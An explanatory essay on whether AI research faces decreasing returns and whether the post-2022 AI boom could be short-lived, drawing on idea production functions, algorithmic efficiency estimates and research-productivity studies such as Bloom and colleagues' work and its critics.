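# Decreasing returns to AI research and investment, and whether the AI boom will be short-lived

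## What are decreasing returns, and what could be short-lived about the AI boom?

AI research has decreasing returns if each additional unit of input, such as a researcher's year of work, a rack of chips or a dollar, yields less improvement than the one before. The AI boom is the period of fast technical progress and fast-growing investment that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Companies have put far more into AI every year of the boom, but they cannot keep multiplying their spending forever. If AI also keeps getting harder to improve, the boom could end before AI becomes transformative, meaning able to change the economy on the scale of an industrial revolution.

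Judged by results, AI progress has looked steady over the last two years, and faster than before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the field, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached about 162 the following June. Epoch AI also estimated that the pace rose from roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 to 15 afterwards.

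The inputs to AI development seem to be growing exponentially. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that the computing behind notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Spending on computing is growing at similar rates, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

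That mismatch does not by itself show decreasing returns, because an index point has no natural size, and the shape of the curve depends on the scale chosen. Another common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On that scale, progress across the same models looks exponential. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a doubling every four to seven months. A better starting point for AI research is the computing power that a better method saves, which has a unit of its own.

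### Inputs, efficiency and productivity

Research inputs are the researchers, computing for experiments, data and money that go into AI research. Compute means computing operations. Training compute is used to produce a model, and inference compute is used to run it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of models, and the rest into experimental work.

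Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a fixed level of performance requires. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared later methods with AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet's score on the same test took 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that for language models, the kind behind chatbots, the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

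Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company with four times the chips and methods three times as efficient can train as if it had twelve times the chips and the old methods. This is a simplification, perhaps a serious one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the gain from better methods depends heavily on model size, with much of it appearing only at large scale. An earlier estimate had put ten years of algorithmic progress at 22,000-fold, but they thought the figure could be as low as 20-fold for models trained with very little compute, which is less than the gain from hardware alone over the same decade.

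Research productivity is the rate of improvement divided by the research inputs that produced it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) use this ratio in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measure improvement proportionally, so going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 100 to 200, and they acknowledge that a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" By this measure, if algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, AI research productivity falls by two thirds every year, though the decline would not be visible from the models alone.

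### Three claims that people run together

People who predict the end of the AI boom tend to conflate decreasing returns, slower capability progress and a collapse in investment, though any one of these can happen without the others.

Computer chips are the standard example of decreasing returns without a slowdown. For nearly half a century, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew roughly 35% a year, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues calculated that by the time they wrote, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had fallen by 6.8% a year over that period. The industry kept up the pace by hiring more researchers, so its investment in research grew instead of collapsing.

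AI progress has already slowed once during the present boom without causing a bust. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023. The next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, arrived almost a year later and scored 126.5. The margins of error are several points either way, so the true gain may have been larger, but the year was flat compared with later ones. AI companies kept multiplying their spending throughout, and the index then began to rise faster than before. A slowdown can also happen without decreasing returns. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, remark that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today. That slowdown would come from having fewer people doing research, since the research itself would be no harder.

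Investment can fall for reasons that have little to do with research. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. A rise in interest rates, or a panic in another market, could cut off that money even if models kept improving on schedule. Politics can also reduce investment, and they cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that fell through in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. These failures are far from a collapse in investment, and the current boom has not yet had one, so this argument rests on a mechanism rather than a historical example.

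### The idea production function

To say how much harder research gets, economists use an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of technical progress from the research inputs and the level already reached. The usual version goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software among other fields. With R for research inputs it reads:

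**growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)**

- A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency. The left-hand side is its proportional growth rate, so much per cent a year, and not the absolute amount added.
- R is the flow of research inputs at a given moment.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace and absorbs the choice of units.
- λ (lambda) measures what happens when more people and machines work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the inputs doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only about 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists call this stepping on toes.
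- β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the field advances. If β is 1, then once efficiency has doubled, the same team with the same equipment makes it grow half as fast. The usual name for this is fishing out: the easy fish go first.

If β were zero, a research team of constant size would produce constant exponential growth forever. Many models of economic growth assume this. Bloom and colleagues tested the assumption on chips, crops, medicine and individual firms, and found that research productivity was falling in almost every case they examined.

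The long-run behaviour follows in two steps. If A grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the formula must stay constant, which means that the push from growing inputs exactly offsets the drag from a rising A. In terms of growth rates, λ times the growth of R equals β times the growth of A. Rearranging gives:

**long-run growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R = r × growth of R**

The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research inputs double. If inputs triple every year, efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year when r is 0.5, threefold when r is 1, and ninefold when r is 2.

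A high r means that progress takes less input, but returns still decrease as long as β is above zero, so inputs must keep growing to sustain a steady pace. An r of 1 is an important threshold only if AI systems do the research themselves, because better AI then adds to R. Current estimates of r for AI fall on both sides of 1.

Another weakness of the formula is that historical data often can't separate the two exponents. Steady progress with rising inputs could mean that ideas were getting harder to find (β above zero) or that extra researchers contributed almost nothing (λ near zero). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about estimates for whole economies, and Erdil and colleagues report that the data frequently cannot rule out a λ of zero, which would mean the measured inputs made no difference. If β is above zero, progress fades once inputs stop growing,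 but if β and λ are both close to zero, progress continues much as before and the extra spending was largely wasted.

### What happens if the inputs stop growing

This example shows how quickly the fading happens, using round numbers chosen for ease rather than measured values. Efficiency is growing threefold a year and β is 1. Then every research input is frozen, so the number of researchers, the chips and the data budget stay the same. Since R no longer changes, λ drops out of the calculation.

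When β is 1, efficiency after the freeze grows by a fixed amount each year, about 1.1 times its level at the moment of the freeze (1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3), instead of by a fixed multiple as before.

| Years after the freeze | Efficiency if inputs had kept growing | Efficiency with frozen inputs | Yearly growth rate at that point, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 200% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 69% |
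| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 41% |
| 3 | 27 | 4.3 | 29% |
| 4 | 81 | 5.4 | 23% |
| 5 | 243 | 6.5 | 18% |

After five years, efficiency has risen about 6.5-fold instead of 243-fold. Most of the loss comes early, with the growth rate falling by about two thirds within a year. Decreasing returns with flat inputs slow progress but do not stop it. The size of the slowdown depends on β. The five-year gain would be about 14-fold at a β of 0.5 and about 3.5-fold at a β of 2.

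The same freeze looks worse when measured in capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 6.5 ECI points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold. If training compute stops growing along with everything else, only the gains in the table's efficiency column would still raise the index. They would add roughly 5 points in the first year and little more than 1 point in the fifth, compared with 14 a year recently. This is rough arithmetic on an uncertain estimate, but a customer comparing one year's model with the next could reasonably call it a stall.

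Flat budgets would slow AI progress less than flat inputs would. The price of compute falls quickly, so the same money buys more of it every year, although wages don't fall in the same way. A bust would slow progress more than either, because researchers and chips would leave the field.

All of this assumes that algorithmic efficiency can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, which the findings of Gundlach and colleagues put in some doubt. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as far as there is training compute to exploit them. In that model, capabilities eventually stop improving if compute is frozen. They also suggest a more optimistic reading of the same evidence. Researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because compute kept growing, and might have found other kinds if it had not. No one has tested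 this at the frontier by holding compute fixed. A complete stop is best treated as the far end of the range, but the possibility means that the prediction of a slowdown rather than a stop depends on the formula used.

### The argument for a short-lived boom

Put together as carefully as possible, the case that the boom will be short-lived is a chain of premises:

1. Improving AI gets harder as AI advances, so each further doubling of efficiency takes more research inputs than the last.
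2. The steady pace of recent years therefore rests on inputs that multiply every year, and it would fade if they levelled off.
3. The inputs cannot go on multiplying. Power, chips and skilled people are all limited, and so is money: a budget that triples every year is 243 times larger after five. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that AI research will "run out of GDP".
4. AI systems that do AI research will not make up the shortfall in time, because they also need compute for experiments and because some of the work will still wait for humans.
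5. Capability progress therefore slows while AI is still short of transformative, and before revenue has grown enough to carry the investment.
6. Investors paid for today's budgets in the expectation of tomorrow's capabilities. When these fail to arrive they withdraw, and investment falls sharply instead of levelling off.
7. Smaller budgets cut the research inputs, which slows progress further and puts off any recovery.

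The support for these premises is very uneven. Decades of data from other industries support the claim that research gets harder, but the evidence from AI itself is much more recent. The claim that inputs cannot multiply forever follows almost from arithmetic alone, and the only dispute is about when they will stop multiplying. Specialists disagree most about the premise on automated research. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback from AI to AI research is currently too weak to sustain itself but is strengthening, while Tadepalli's simulations give about even odds.

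Scaling trends cannot establish that slower progress would make investment collapse, because that depends on how investors behave. A company that no longer has to train a much larger model every few months might keep more of what its existing models earn, which its investors might welcome. Investment could also collapse for reasons mostly unrelated to decreasing returns. If companies build more data centres than they can fill, or borrow on terms they cannot meet, the boom would be short-lived for the people who paid for it, but this would be very little evidence about how hard AI is to improve.

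The whole chain also depends on timing. Limits on spending matter to the thesis only if they take effect before AI becomes transformative. In the illustration above, efficiency rises 243-fold over five years if inputs keep growing throughout, but only 6.5-fold if they level off immediately. So someone can accept that research is getting harder and that the money will run out, and still expect the boom to last until AI becomes transformative.

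## Why might AI research get harder as it advances?

The β in the idea production function measures how quickly AI research gets harder but not why, and the forecast depends partly on the reason. If researchers have already made the easy discoveries, progress may have to wait for a new kind of method. If they are instead crowding around the same few ideas, part of the difficulty comes from how the field is organised, and working on a wider range of ideas would reduce it.

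### The easiest discoveries come first

The simplest explanation is fishing out, which means that researchers make the easy improvements first. Many of these work only once. For example, text from the web contains many copies of the same passages, and training a language model on them repeatedly wastes compute. Deleting the copies reduces this waste, but developers can't repeat the gain once the copies are gone. Developers could also gain only once from correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. In 2022, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for their training text. It trained a model a quarter the size of an earlier one on more than four times as much text, and the smaller model did better for about the same compute.

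How much this matters depends on where past gains came from. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, attributes most of the improvement in algorithmic efficiency to the accumulation of many small changes. If so, running out of any one kind of change would hardly slow progress. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, trace most of the gain they could explain to the switch from older language networks to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's chatbots. If they are right, much of past progress came from one discovery that researchers cannot make again.

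Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gave a more general version of the argument. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, was writing against the idea of a technological singularity, the point at which machines redesign themselves and their intelligence starts to grow exponentially. People who expect one typically assume that each generation of AI improves on the last by a roughly constant fraction. Walsh replied that most AI systems had shown quick gains at first and then great difficulty. A system could even improve itself infinitely many times without getting far. Suppose it starts at 1, and each improvement is half the size of the one before:

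**1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2**

However many generations follow, the system never gets beyond doubling its original intelligence.

The ceiling in this example exists because the gains shrink so quickly. If they shrank more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, there would be no ceiling. The total would pass 2 after three improvements and 10 after more than 12,000. Walsh's halving is a much more pessimistic assumption, and he offered it as an illustration rather than a measurement. He still expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

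People can also easily mistake the limits of one method for the limits of a whole field. The NESS (2010), the website of the New England Skeptical Society, used speech recognition as an example of decreasing returns. Accuracy was improving more and more slowly, and the post suggested, with figures meant only as illustration, that each further 1% might be ten times harder than the last. Six years later, Walsh named speech recognition among the fields that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) had dramatically improved, largely through bigger networks and more data. The older methods may well have been running out of easy gains, but deep learning made more of them possible.

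The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil built a general theory on this pattern. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes it as a cascade of S-curves. Each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a successor with a steeper curve takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. Kurzweil's critic Theodore Modis thinks the whole sequence could be the middle of one larger S-curve. It is hard to tell which view is right while the growth is still happening, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

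Neither Modis's nor Kurzweil's method inspires much confidence. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92% and still rising. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects that Kurzweil picked technologies that fit his law and left out those that didn't.

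The AI boom depends as much on when a new paradigm, or basic approach, arrives as on whether one does. Genewein and colleagues list a paradigm change as one of four routes beyond human-level AI, and they think the current paradigm might reach its natural limits by the end of this decade. A new paradigm that arrived ten years after that would support Kurzweil's theory but come too late for today's investors.

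### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves offered a different explanation in a 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article that disputed Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. They argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories have to become. This "complexity brake", as they called it, would slow research even if there were always more to discover.

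To apply this to AI, Allen and Greaves needed a further premise about the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that scientists were unlikely to reach the necessary understanding by 2045, because they had only just begun to understand the brain. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

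Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which holds far less information than the brain's wiring. Much of the wiring must therefore follow repeated patterns, leaving scientists with less to understand than Allen and Greaves supposed. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that this understanding was unnecessary because scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems without understanding them.

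Deep learning then advanced without brain scans or a detailed theory of cognition. Developers choose a network's structure and a training procedure, and the training sets billions of internal values that no person designed. They still cannot fully explain how the resulting models work. This is strong evidence against the brake as Allen and Greaves applied it, because AI improved enormously while the understanding they thought it needed remained far off.

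A weaker version of the argument may still hold. Walsh suggested that AI systems might keep improving exponentially while the problems they must solve to become more intelligent get harder even faster. Modern AI systems are also becoming more complicated. If Genewein and colleagues are right that efficiency comes from many accumulated small changes, each new change has to work with all the earlier ones, which probably makes it harder to find and more expensive to test. This inference is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence from inside AI companies.

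### More to learn, and more people involved

In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones described a problem he called the burden of knowledge. Each generation of researchers inherits more knowledge than the last and must learn a good part of it before contributing anything new. They can train for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialise more narrowly and depend on colleagues for the rest. Narrow specialists need larger teams, so each discovery takes more people.

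AI teams have grown. Three people wrote the paper that introduced AlexNet in 2012, and eight wrote the Transformer paper in 2017, while hundreds of people work on a leading model today. But this growth could have causes other than researchers having more to learn. For example, a training run that occupies an entire data centre needs many engineers to keep it going.

Entry into the field also looks easier than the theory suggests. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, counted nearly half a million cases in which computer scientists switched into AI from other areas. If the field demanded ever longer preparation, switching should have become rare. Perhaps deep learning made much older expertise unnecessary, so a newcomer to speech recognition no longer had to master decades of work on phonetics. If so, a new paradigm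 could reduce the burden of knowledge as well as open up easy gains.

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter made a related argument about whole societies in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by adding specialists, organisations and rules, which all take resources to maintain. The most useful additions tend to come first, so later ones bring less benefit for the resources they use. Tainter counted scientific research among his examples, but his theory is about the rise and fall of civilisations and is of little use for predicting how one industry will fare over a decade.

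Fisher and Severini discuss a mechanism that is easier to apply to AI. As an economy becomes more complex, its sectors depend more on one another, so slow innovation in one can hold up the rest. They distinguish three possible futures. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, technology advances steadily. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier, and growth keeps accelerating. They don't estimate how likely each future is, but AI research does have a bottleneck of this kind in its compute for experiments, because a laboratory with too few chips has to leave some of its ideas untested.

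### When researchers crowd into the same ideas

These explanations all attribute the difficulty to the subject itself. Lu and colleagues (October 2026) argue that it also depends on how researchers divide their attention. New methods usually combine existing ideas. When one method is so successful that almost everyone adopts it, the alternatives that might have led to its successor don't get developed. A large field that converges on one paradigm, they argue, therefore explores fewer directions than its size would suggest.

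Part of this is the familiar problem of researchers duplicating one another's work, which is captured by λ in the idea production function. Lu and colleagues add that crowding does lasting harm, because it uses up the variety that later research depends on.

One study of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 measured how unevenly attention was spread across topics. It took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated each year's Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword receives equal attention and approaches 1 if a few receive nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 through the rise of the web and the first years of deep learning, then climbed to 0.33 in the eight years after the Transformer appeared in 2017. Inequality in citations also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, and AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over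 55%.

Researchers, as well as research topics, have shifted toward AI. Lu and colleagues sorted 3.7 million authors into AI, systems and theory according to what they mostly published each year, and found 918,862 changes of field, 53.8% of them into AI. That figure covers all 36 years studied, and AI gained more researchers than it lost in each, so it reflects a long-term trend rather than a sudden rush after 2017. Lu and colleagues describe the people who switch as mostly mid-career, with the probability of switching peaking at age 31.8. But their regression defines age as years since an author's first publication, which would put the peak about three decades into a career, later than the description suggests.

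Peer review showed signs of strain over the same period. In 73,089 reviews, reviewers' average confidence in their judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Lu and colleagues suspect that reviewers now receive more papers outside their expertise. They saw the decline at both AI and other venues, but apart from one long-running AI conference, nearly all the conferences in their sample enter it only in 2021 or later, so some of the fall could come from the changing mix of conferences.

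Lu and colleagues track the life cycle of ideas, treating each noun in a paper's title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. It counts as dead after three years below that standard, though it can later revive. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, but fell after each jump.

They then fitted an S-curve to the number of active ideas in each period, with a ceiling like the one ecologists use for population growth. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the number of active ideas later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and steeply after the Transformer. Since large language models arrived, the number has begun to bend downwards before reaching the new ceiling. Lu and colleagues conclude that the ideas from bigger breakthroughs run out faster, although they say the period after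 2022 is too short for a definitive claim.

Nouns are a rough proxy for ideas. "Attention", "diffusion" and "agent" were ordinary words long before AI researchers gave them technical meanings, so the method would not count those ideas as new, though it would count the name of a minor dataset if enough papers mentioned it. Lu and colleagues got the same pattern with noun phrases, which would catch a term such as "diffusion model" but still give a trivial idea the same weight as an important one. The spread of chatbots since 2022 may also have changed how researchers word their abstracts without changing what they study.

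The fitted ceilings are even less reliable. Each curve has six adjustable parameters, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly counts, so very different ceilings could fit almost equally well. Modis's internet forecast shows how far off such a ceiling can be. Some of the apparent downturn could also come from incomplete data. A noun qualifies for 2024 only if it also appears in ten papers from 2025, but the data come from a snapshot taken in December 2025, probably before the database had all of that year's papers.

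Structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules such as proteins, gives the theory mixed support. New ideas in the field rose and fell after cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, and again after AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Cryo-electron microscopy came out of academic work on instruments, so the cycle does not seem to require corporate sponsorship. But AlphaFold produced relatively few new ideas. According to Lu and colleagues, it probably mainly revived old ones that had nearly gone dormant, which suggests that a breakthrough can restore variety as well as reduce it.

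Attempts to manage the crowding could make it worse. Several large conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more papers. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of them very prolific. The more strongly the number of reviews depended on the number of submissions, the more closely the accepted papers clustered around the tastes of those five. But the simulation gave reviewers' tastes far more weight than a paper's quality, and Lu and colleagues present the result as an illustration of what could happen rather than a prediction.

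A bigger limitation is that publications leave out much of the research that matters most to the boom. The leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so the variety of approaches inside them could be growing or shrinking without showing up in papers. Less variety in published research also doesn't necessarily mean slower progress, since Epoch AI's index began to rise faster in 2024, well after attention had started to narrow.

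Lu and colleagues accept that concentrating on one approach can be an efficient way to develop the current paradigm, but they are concerned about finding the next one. The danger they describe would therefore become serious only if present methods ran out of easy gains. Companies would then need an alternative quickly, and if the theory is right, their heavy spending on the winning approach would have made one harder to find.

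## Has AI research become less productive?

There are plausible reasons for AI research to get harder, but to find out whether it has become less productive, we need to measure its inputs and outputs. The standard method, which Bloom and colleagues use, is to divide a field's growth rate by its number of researchers.

The "effective number of researchers" is an indirect count, calculated by dividing research budgets by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. It represents how many graduates the budgets could have hired, so spending on equipment and materials counts as an equivalent number of people. In theory, the measure also accounts for falling talent, because a weaker researcher should earn less and so add less to the total.

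### Chips and the wider economy

Moore's law is the best-known case of declining research productivity. Chip density grew steadily, so the measured decline depends entirely on how much research inputs grew. Bloom and colleagues calculated an 18-fold rise in researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014.

That figure depends heavily on what counts as chip research. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010, so much of its later budget may have had little to do with Moore's law. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the rise shrank to 8-fold. When they counted Intel alone, it grew to 347-fold, largely because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Research productivity falls in every version, but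 by a very uncertain amount.

For the American economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research output by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold. Slower growth in total factor productivity accounted for less than a factor of two. Research productivity therefore halved about every 13 years, and if that continues, the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

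A short halving time does not mean that research has poor returns. The table gives some of Bloom and colleagues' results and the returns to research, r, that those results imply. Bloom and colleagues assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress (λ = 1), so r is 1/β.

| Field | Period | Years for research productivity to halve | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | 13 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
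| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields (the faster-declining of two estimates) | 1969–2009 | 7 | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| Sales of listed companies | 3 decades | 6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet each doubling of chip research produced about five doublings of chip density. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity fell so quickly in chips because research effort grew so quickly. The same could be true of AI, where inputs have grown much faster than they did in chips. If so, AI research productivity could fall steeply even while returns were excellent.

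In medical research on cancer, productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then declined. In 1985, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one by 2006. Bloom and colleagues conclude that in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. Deep learning is young enough that a few years of rising productivity would be weak evidence about the next decade.

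### What the critics leave standing

The most thorough criticism came from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021). They first object that Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises chip density by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen 64,197-fold between 1971 and 2014 rather than falling 18-fold, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also asked, more briefly, why the percentage definition should be the benchmark.

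Guzey and colleagues also found that the unit used to measure progress changes between cases. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved, an absolute amount, because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. They measured progress in crop yields in percentages, even though yields also rose in a straight line.

In their reply, printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues agreed that ideas have no natural unit and said that their subject was exponential growth. If a field needs exponentially more research just to grow in a straight line, then exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Guzey and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the definition of an idea is irrelevant if the question is whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. That is the question that matters for the AI boom, so this objection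 weakens the original paper's title much more than it weakens the paper's use here.

The objection to total factor productivity is stronger. US total factor productivity fell slightly between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was 5% lower in 2019 than in 1970, though its income per person had doubled. The measure also responds to recessions and to how well an economy allocates its resources, and it largely misses free products such as Wikipedia. The 13-year halving time for the whole economy therefore deserves little confidence.

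Guzey and colleagues also tested the robustness of the chip result by looking for assumptions that would eliminate it. They started from the 8-fold rise, then supposed that half of semiconductor research now serves other purposes, that the field has lost its best people to software, and that ageing companies have become less efficient. Together these assumptions turn the 18-fold fall in research productivity into a doubling. But Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but the test gives little reason to doubt that productivity fell.

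They also argue that a decline within one field cannot show a general decline, because new fields keep appearing. An economist studying vacuum tubes would not have foreseen the transistor. Bloom and colleagues answer this objection with data for the whole economy, which is their weakest evidence. For the same reason, even if we measured research productivity well under AI's current paradigm, we would not know how productive research would be under the next one.

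### Choosing a measure of AI's output

Applying the method to AI requires a measure of output, and the obvious measures give different results. In their review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) count at least five ways to measure research productivity and report that these measures do not rise and fall together. They cite an analysis of 2.1 million preprints in which output per researcher rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. Measures of novelty and disruption showed no comparable gain. Counting papers would therefore show rising productivity even if researchers were not producing more important work.

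Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared several measures over as much as five decades. Their outputs were AI papers, AI patents, the strength of chess programs, two standard tests, and an index they built from 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset. For inputs they used the total stock of computing power in the United States and the number of people employed there as computer scientists or systems analysts. They combined these in a standard economic formula:

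**output = A × compute^0.2 × workers^0.8**

The constant A sets the overall level of output. With these exponents, doubling compute alone raises output by about 15%, doubling the workforce alone raises it by about 74%, and doubling both doubles it.

They based the 0.2 exponent for compute on income shares in American scientific research and development services, not on any data on AI. About 80% of the value produced in that industry goes to employees, which leaves 20% for compute in their formula, since in a competitive market each input's share of income should match its contribution. When they checked the formula against past data, it accounted for 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents, but only 66% to 79% for chess and the test-based measures, some of which had as few as nine yearly values. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years while compute doubled about every two,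 which is roughly what an exponent of 0.2 would give for compute alone.

The test-based measures doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the formula predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that their compute data partly explain the gap. They used a series for all American computing and assumed that AI's share of it stayed constant. But the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was equivalent to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI's share of compute rose that quickly, the compute used for AI grew far faster than their data show.

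Their result is evidence of decreasing returns to compute on its own, though it comes mostly from wage data. It cannot show whether research has become harder over time, because the formula has no counterpart to β. The 0.2 is also not an estimate of r. They also remark that the AI winters do not stand out in their data. This is weak evidence that a collapse in funding does little harm, because their series have only one value per decade before 2000 and could easily miss a six-year slump.

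Another problem with test scores is that they can show decreasing returns where there are none. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues against the idea that AI will soon improve itself at an accelerating rate. Part of his evidence is a chart of yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. The gain fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns.

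No model can score more than 100% on MMLU. Once the best score passes 83.9%, another gain of 16.1 points is impossible, however productive the research. Suppose that developers halve a model's errors every year, starting from a score of 60%:

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Errors compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – | – |
| 1 | 80% | 20 | half |
| 2 | 90% | 10 | half |
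| 3 | 95% | 5 | half |
| 4 | 97.5% | 2.5 | half |

The gains shrink to an eighth of their original size even though progress in reducing errors never slows. Error rates are also an imperfect measure, because the last questions to be solved may be harder than the first, or the answer key may be wrong.

The spending figures are also doubtful. El Louadi took them from PitchBook, CB Insights and McKinsey. The first two mainly track investment in private companies, so the totals may reflect money raised rather than money spent on research. Even accurate totals would cover a whole industry, most of which was not trying to raise the record on one test. AI research may well have decreasing returns, but this comparison would show them even if it didn't.

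Douglas and Verstyuk's index avoids the ceiling by adding new tests as they appear, so it rises when researchers write more tests as well as when models improve. Algorithmic efficiency has neither problem, because the compute needed for a given result can keep falling indefinitely and is always measured in the same unit.

### How fast is algorithmic efficiency growing?

Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency vary widely. The usual reference point is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which put the gain for language models at nearly threefold a year. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published a new estimate of about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for what it called catch-up progress.

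Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. It is probably faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. These savings matter a great deal to customers and competitors. But a laboratory trying to build the most capable model has no stronger model to copy, so the catch-up rate is a poor measure of how quickly its research is advancing.

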